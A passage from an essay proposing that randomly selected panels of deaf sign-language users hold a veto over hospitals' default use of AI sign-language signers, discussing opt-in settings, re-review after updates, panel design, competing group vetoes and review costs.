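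Bouricius expects the same effect in lawmaking. The volunteers who draft bills in his system might hold extreme views, but they would moderate their proposals because a separate jury has the final vote. The Athenian courts had a similarly limited role, since they could annul decrees but couldn't pass laws.

A veto makes the developer concede only enough to win the panel's approval. In the example, the third version would have satisfied 40 panelists, but the developer has no reason to offer it first when the second will pass. Panelists who want the third version can vote against the second, but the developer might then withdraw the signer altogether. A threat to withdraw it could also persuade panelists to accept a version they dislike. The health service could limit these risks by requiring in the contract that the supplier keep offering the signer on request.

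The developer's simplest response to a refusal is to fix the fault and resubmit. If the panel objected to misread drug names, the developer could make the machine show every drug name in text and ask the patient to confirm it. The referee would check that the new version addresses the panel's reasons for refusing, and the same panel could reconvene for a day to vote on it.

Another response is to make the signer opt-in. Yuan (2026), in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, tells users of Google's new phones to add the feature to their keyboard if they want it. This works on a phone because one person's choice takes nothing from anyone else. In a hospital, a patient in pain would have to know about the option and ask for it, and managers who see the screen in use might still stop booking interpreters. *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing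 people's views on the technology, quotes a participant who feared that poor tools would make hearing people less willing to accommodate deaf people, because they would think "there's an app for that".

An opt-in setting is therefore a good remedy only if patients who don't choose the screen still get an interpreter. After complaints about video interpreting, the hospital network that Caruso contacted changed its procedure so that patients at all its hospitals can request an in-person interpreter. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people to choose* supports the principle, though it concerns International Sign at events rather than hospital care.

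The developer could also limit the signer to some settings or regions. For example, the machine might sign at check-in and leave diagnoses to interpreters. If the trial found far more errors with one regional dialect, the panel could refuse the default in that region and allow it elsewhere. But the region with the most errors may also have the fewest interpreters, and refusing the default there would then take the service away from the patients with the fewest alternatives.

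Opt-in versions also answer part of the complaint that a veto harms members who wanted the service. If a panel refuses only the default, the patient at the small hospital can still ask for the screen. Removing that choice is a bigger step and should require more than a simple majority, perhaps two-thirds. A panel might still do it if the machine were dangerous in ways patients can't detect, such as confidently signing the wrong dose.

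If the panel refuses an AI signer that is already in use, the hospitals also need a transition period. Restoring the old software takes minutes, but bringing interpreters back takes much longer. If the screens went off on the day of the verdict, some patients would have neither a signer nor an interpreter. The hospitals could get 60 days to rebook interpreters before the screens go off.

### Expiry and new versions

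A verdict on one version of the machine may not hold for a much better or worse one. Mushkani would have procurement contracts require a new authorization after any material change in a system's behavior. "Material" is hard to define, because a developer may update its model every few weeks. The test team could keep a set of staged consultations private and run the machine through them after every update. An approval would stand as long as the rate of serious mistakes didn't rise significantly and hospitals didn't extend the screen to new uses. After a refusal, the developer would be entitled to a new hearing if the machine clearly improved on the same test.

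Without such a rule, the developer could keep submitting the same version to new panels until one accepts it. If 55% of signers want to block the default, a panel of 45 will block it about 75% of the time. The chance that three panels in a row block it is 0.75^3, or about 42%, so the default would more likely than not get through within three tries. Opponents could likewise keep petitioning against an approval until a panel blocks it. Both sides should have to show that something has changed before a new panel hears the case.

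Both kinds of verdict should also lapse after about two years, because panelists' reasons go out of date even if the machine doesn't change. Patients may have got used to screens, or hospitals may have broken a promise. When a refusal lapses, the machine should stay off, but the developer should be able to give notice again without proving an improvement. When an approval lapses, signers should be able to request a new review on the same terms.

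Any guarantee of interpreters that a developer or hospital offers to win a panel's approval should last until the next verdict, because compliance can lapse when an agreement expires. Connecticut Public's *Interpreter Shortage Challenges Appropriate Medical Care For Deaf Patients* (2022) describes a court-backed agreement under which the state's hospital association hired interpreters for all the hospitals. Advocates say that compliance lapsed after the agreement expired. The national association should check that hospitals keep any guarantee they give.

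### Panel, leaders and organizations

In the procedure described so far, the association asks for reviews and testifies, and the panel alone decides. The association's knowledge reaches the panel openly, as evidence that the developer can challenge. The joint statement from NAD, for example, argues that failing to provide qualified interpreters raises medical costs. Hospital managers would probably dispute that, and panelists could hear both sides. The drawback is that the association has no share in the verdict and may denounce one it dislikes. It may also put less effort into monitoring a compromise it opposed.

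A mixed body would give officers some of the seats, as the Inala jury does with four of its 14. The officers would remember earlier cases and would have to defend the verdict afterwards. But a few fixed seats can change the result a great deal. Suppose only 45% of signers want to block the default, and ten of the 45 seats go to officers who all want to block it. A veto then needs the votes of only 13 of the 35 members chosen by lottery, and the chance of a veto rises from about 25% to about 87%. If a developer wants officers in the room, it would be safer to let them join the discussion without a vote.

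Leaders could instead have a right of appeal to a second panel, which protects the group against a bad draw or a badly run hearing. But if the association may appeal only against approvals, and either panel can block, then a group in which 45% want to block will do so 44% of the time, instead of 25% with a single panel. It is fairer to let both sides appeal and to add up the votes of the two panels. In a group where 55% want to block, that cuts the chance of the wrong verdict from 25% to about 20% if every case goes to a second panel. Because this modest gain doubles the cost, it makes sense to allow appeals only after close votes, or when one side has new evidence or a serious complaint about the hearing.

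Bouricius mentions a proposal by Luigi Bobbio, a scholar of deliberative democracy, to hold two juries on the same topic, one of activists and one drawn by lot, and compare their conclusions. For the hospital default, the association's board could vote on the same three versions in the same week as the panel, with only the panel's vote counting. If both refused, managers would find it hard to blame the result on campaigners or an unlucky draw. If they disagreed, signers would learn how their leaders' views differ from the panel's, which nobody seems to have measured. This would cost almost nothing because the board meets anyway, but the board should keep its vote secret until the panel has voted.

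A system with a referee, a test team, a panel and an association is complicated. newDemocracy answers the same complaint about Bouricius's model by saying that each person's job becomes simpler because nobody has to do every job. That is true for the panelists, but a signer who wants to complain about the screen still has to find out where to go. The association could tell most people.

### The same panel or a new one?

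A standing panel could meet within days of a notice, and its members would need less explanation each time as they learned, for example, to recognize a misleading error rate. But their names would soon become known, giving others a reason to court them, and an unrepresentative draw would affect every case. If a panel from a group split 55 to 45 sat for two years and judged six similar defaults, it would have a 25% chance of starting with the wrong majority and might then get all six wrong. Six fresh panels would make just as many mistakes on average, one or two, but would rarely all be wrong.

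In Bouricius's design, panels that review bills serve overlapping terms of about three years so that members get to know a subject, while the jury that casts the final vote handles one bill and then disbands. Signers could similarly have a small standing group, also chosen by lot, to work with the test team, keep the records and check that organizers follow the rules, while a fresh panel votes on each case.

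The fresh panels could come from a pool recruited once every two years, as the Athenian courts drew their jurors from a yearly pool. A pool of 450 volunteers would supply ten panels of 45 without anybody serving twice. Recruiting in advance saves most of the time that recruitment takes, which makes a 13-week timetable possible. However, a developer or campaign group that got hold of the list would have two years to try to influence the people on it.

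### Many groups with vetoes

If signers can have a veto, so can wheelchair users, religious minorities and speakers of small languages, which could make it hard to change anything. If ten groups each had a veto over the same default and each panel had a 10% chance of refusing, the default would survive about 35% of the time. The referee's test would prevent most such cases, because a default that affects ten groups seldom falls mainly on one of them. The developer can also often switch a behavior off for one group and leave it on for everyone else. For example, a refusal by signers wouldn't change the bedside screen for anyone who doesn't sign.

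Limiting each group to one veto a year would make groups choose their cases carefully, but it would also let a developer use up a group's veto with an obviously bad default before launching the one it cares about. Limiting the number of hearings seems better. If there is money for only six panels a year, a council drawn by lot from all the groups could choose the cases. The remaining defaults would go ahead, so some groups would have a formal right to a panel but get no hearing.

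Two groups may also want opposite things. Individual settings solve many of these conflicts, for example by giving one patient a signer and another captions, but some conflicts happen in a shared space. The machine can read a patient's signing only if a camera is pointed at the bed, and patients recovering from an assault might want no cameras on the ward. A panel of patients who sign could veto a default that turns the camera off, and a panel of assault survivors could veto one that turns it on.

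If each panel had the final word, the hospital would have no permitted setting. The referee could instead have both panels hear the same evidence together and vote separately on the same set of versions. Both might accept a camera that runs only while a patient is signing, in a bed away from the others. If they refused every version, an elected authority would have to choose and give reasons to whichever group lost. Neither group would then hold a full veto on that question, which seems right when each group's refusal would harm the other.

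People outside the group usually have a weaker claim, because the referee has already found that the default mainly affects signers. Doctors and taxpayers could testify and still lose. A law could let a minister overrule a refusal within 30 days by publishing reasons. This would give hearing taxpayers an official to vote against, but it would also make the veto depend on politics. Signers might still prefer this to having no veto, if the law would not pass otherwise.

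### Who pays

A review might cost £300,000, a rough but reasonable guess for planning that includes several hundred staged consultations and pay for panelists, interpreters and facilitators. That is about £3.45 for each of the UK's 87,000 signers. A large developer could easily afford it, but for a small company such as ChatSign, founded in 2024, it could be a large part of a year's budget.

The cost could also discourage companies from helping signers at all, since a company that builds something for them might face several reviews by signers, while one that ignores sign language would rarely face any. ChatSign's chief executive told The National that human interpreters are few in number and not available around the clock, and some signers would prefer a flawed machine to nothing at night. If a levy on all developers' revenue pays for reviews, a company won't pay more for being reviewed,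 but it would still bear the delay.

The supply of sign language interpreters may be a tighter limit than money. The panel would need interpreters for the hearing witnesses, and the trials would need more, when hospitals already can't hire enough. Six interpreters working through 42 hours of hearings would miss about 250 hours of other work, some of it probably in hospitals. Organizers could reduce this loss by recording the expert testimony once, with signed translation, and reusing it for later panels.
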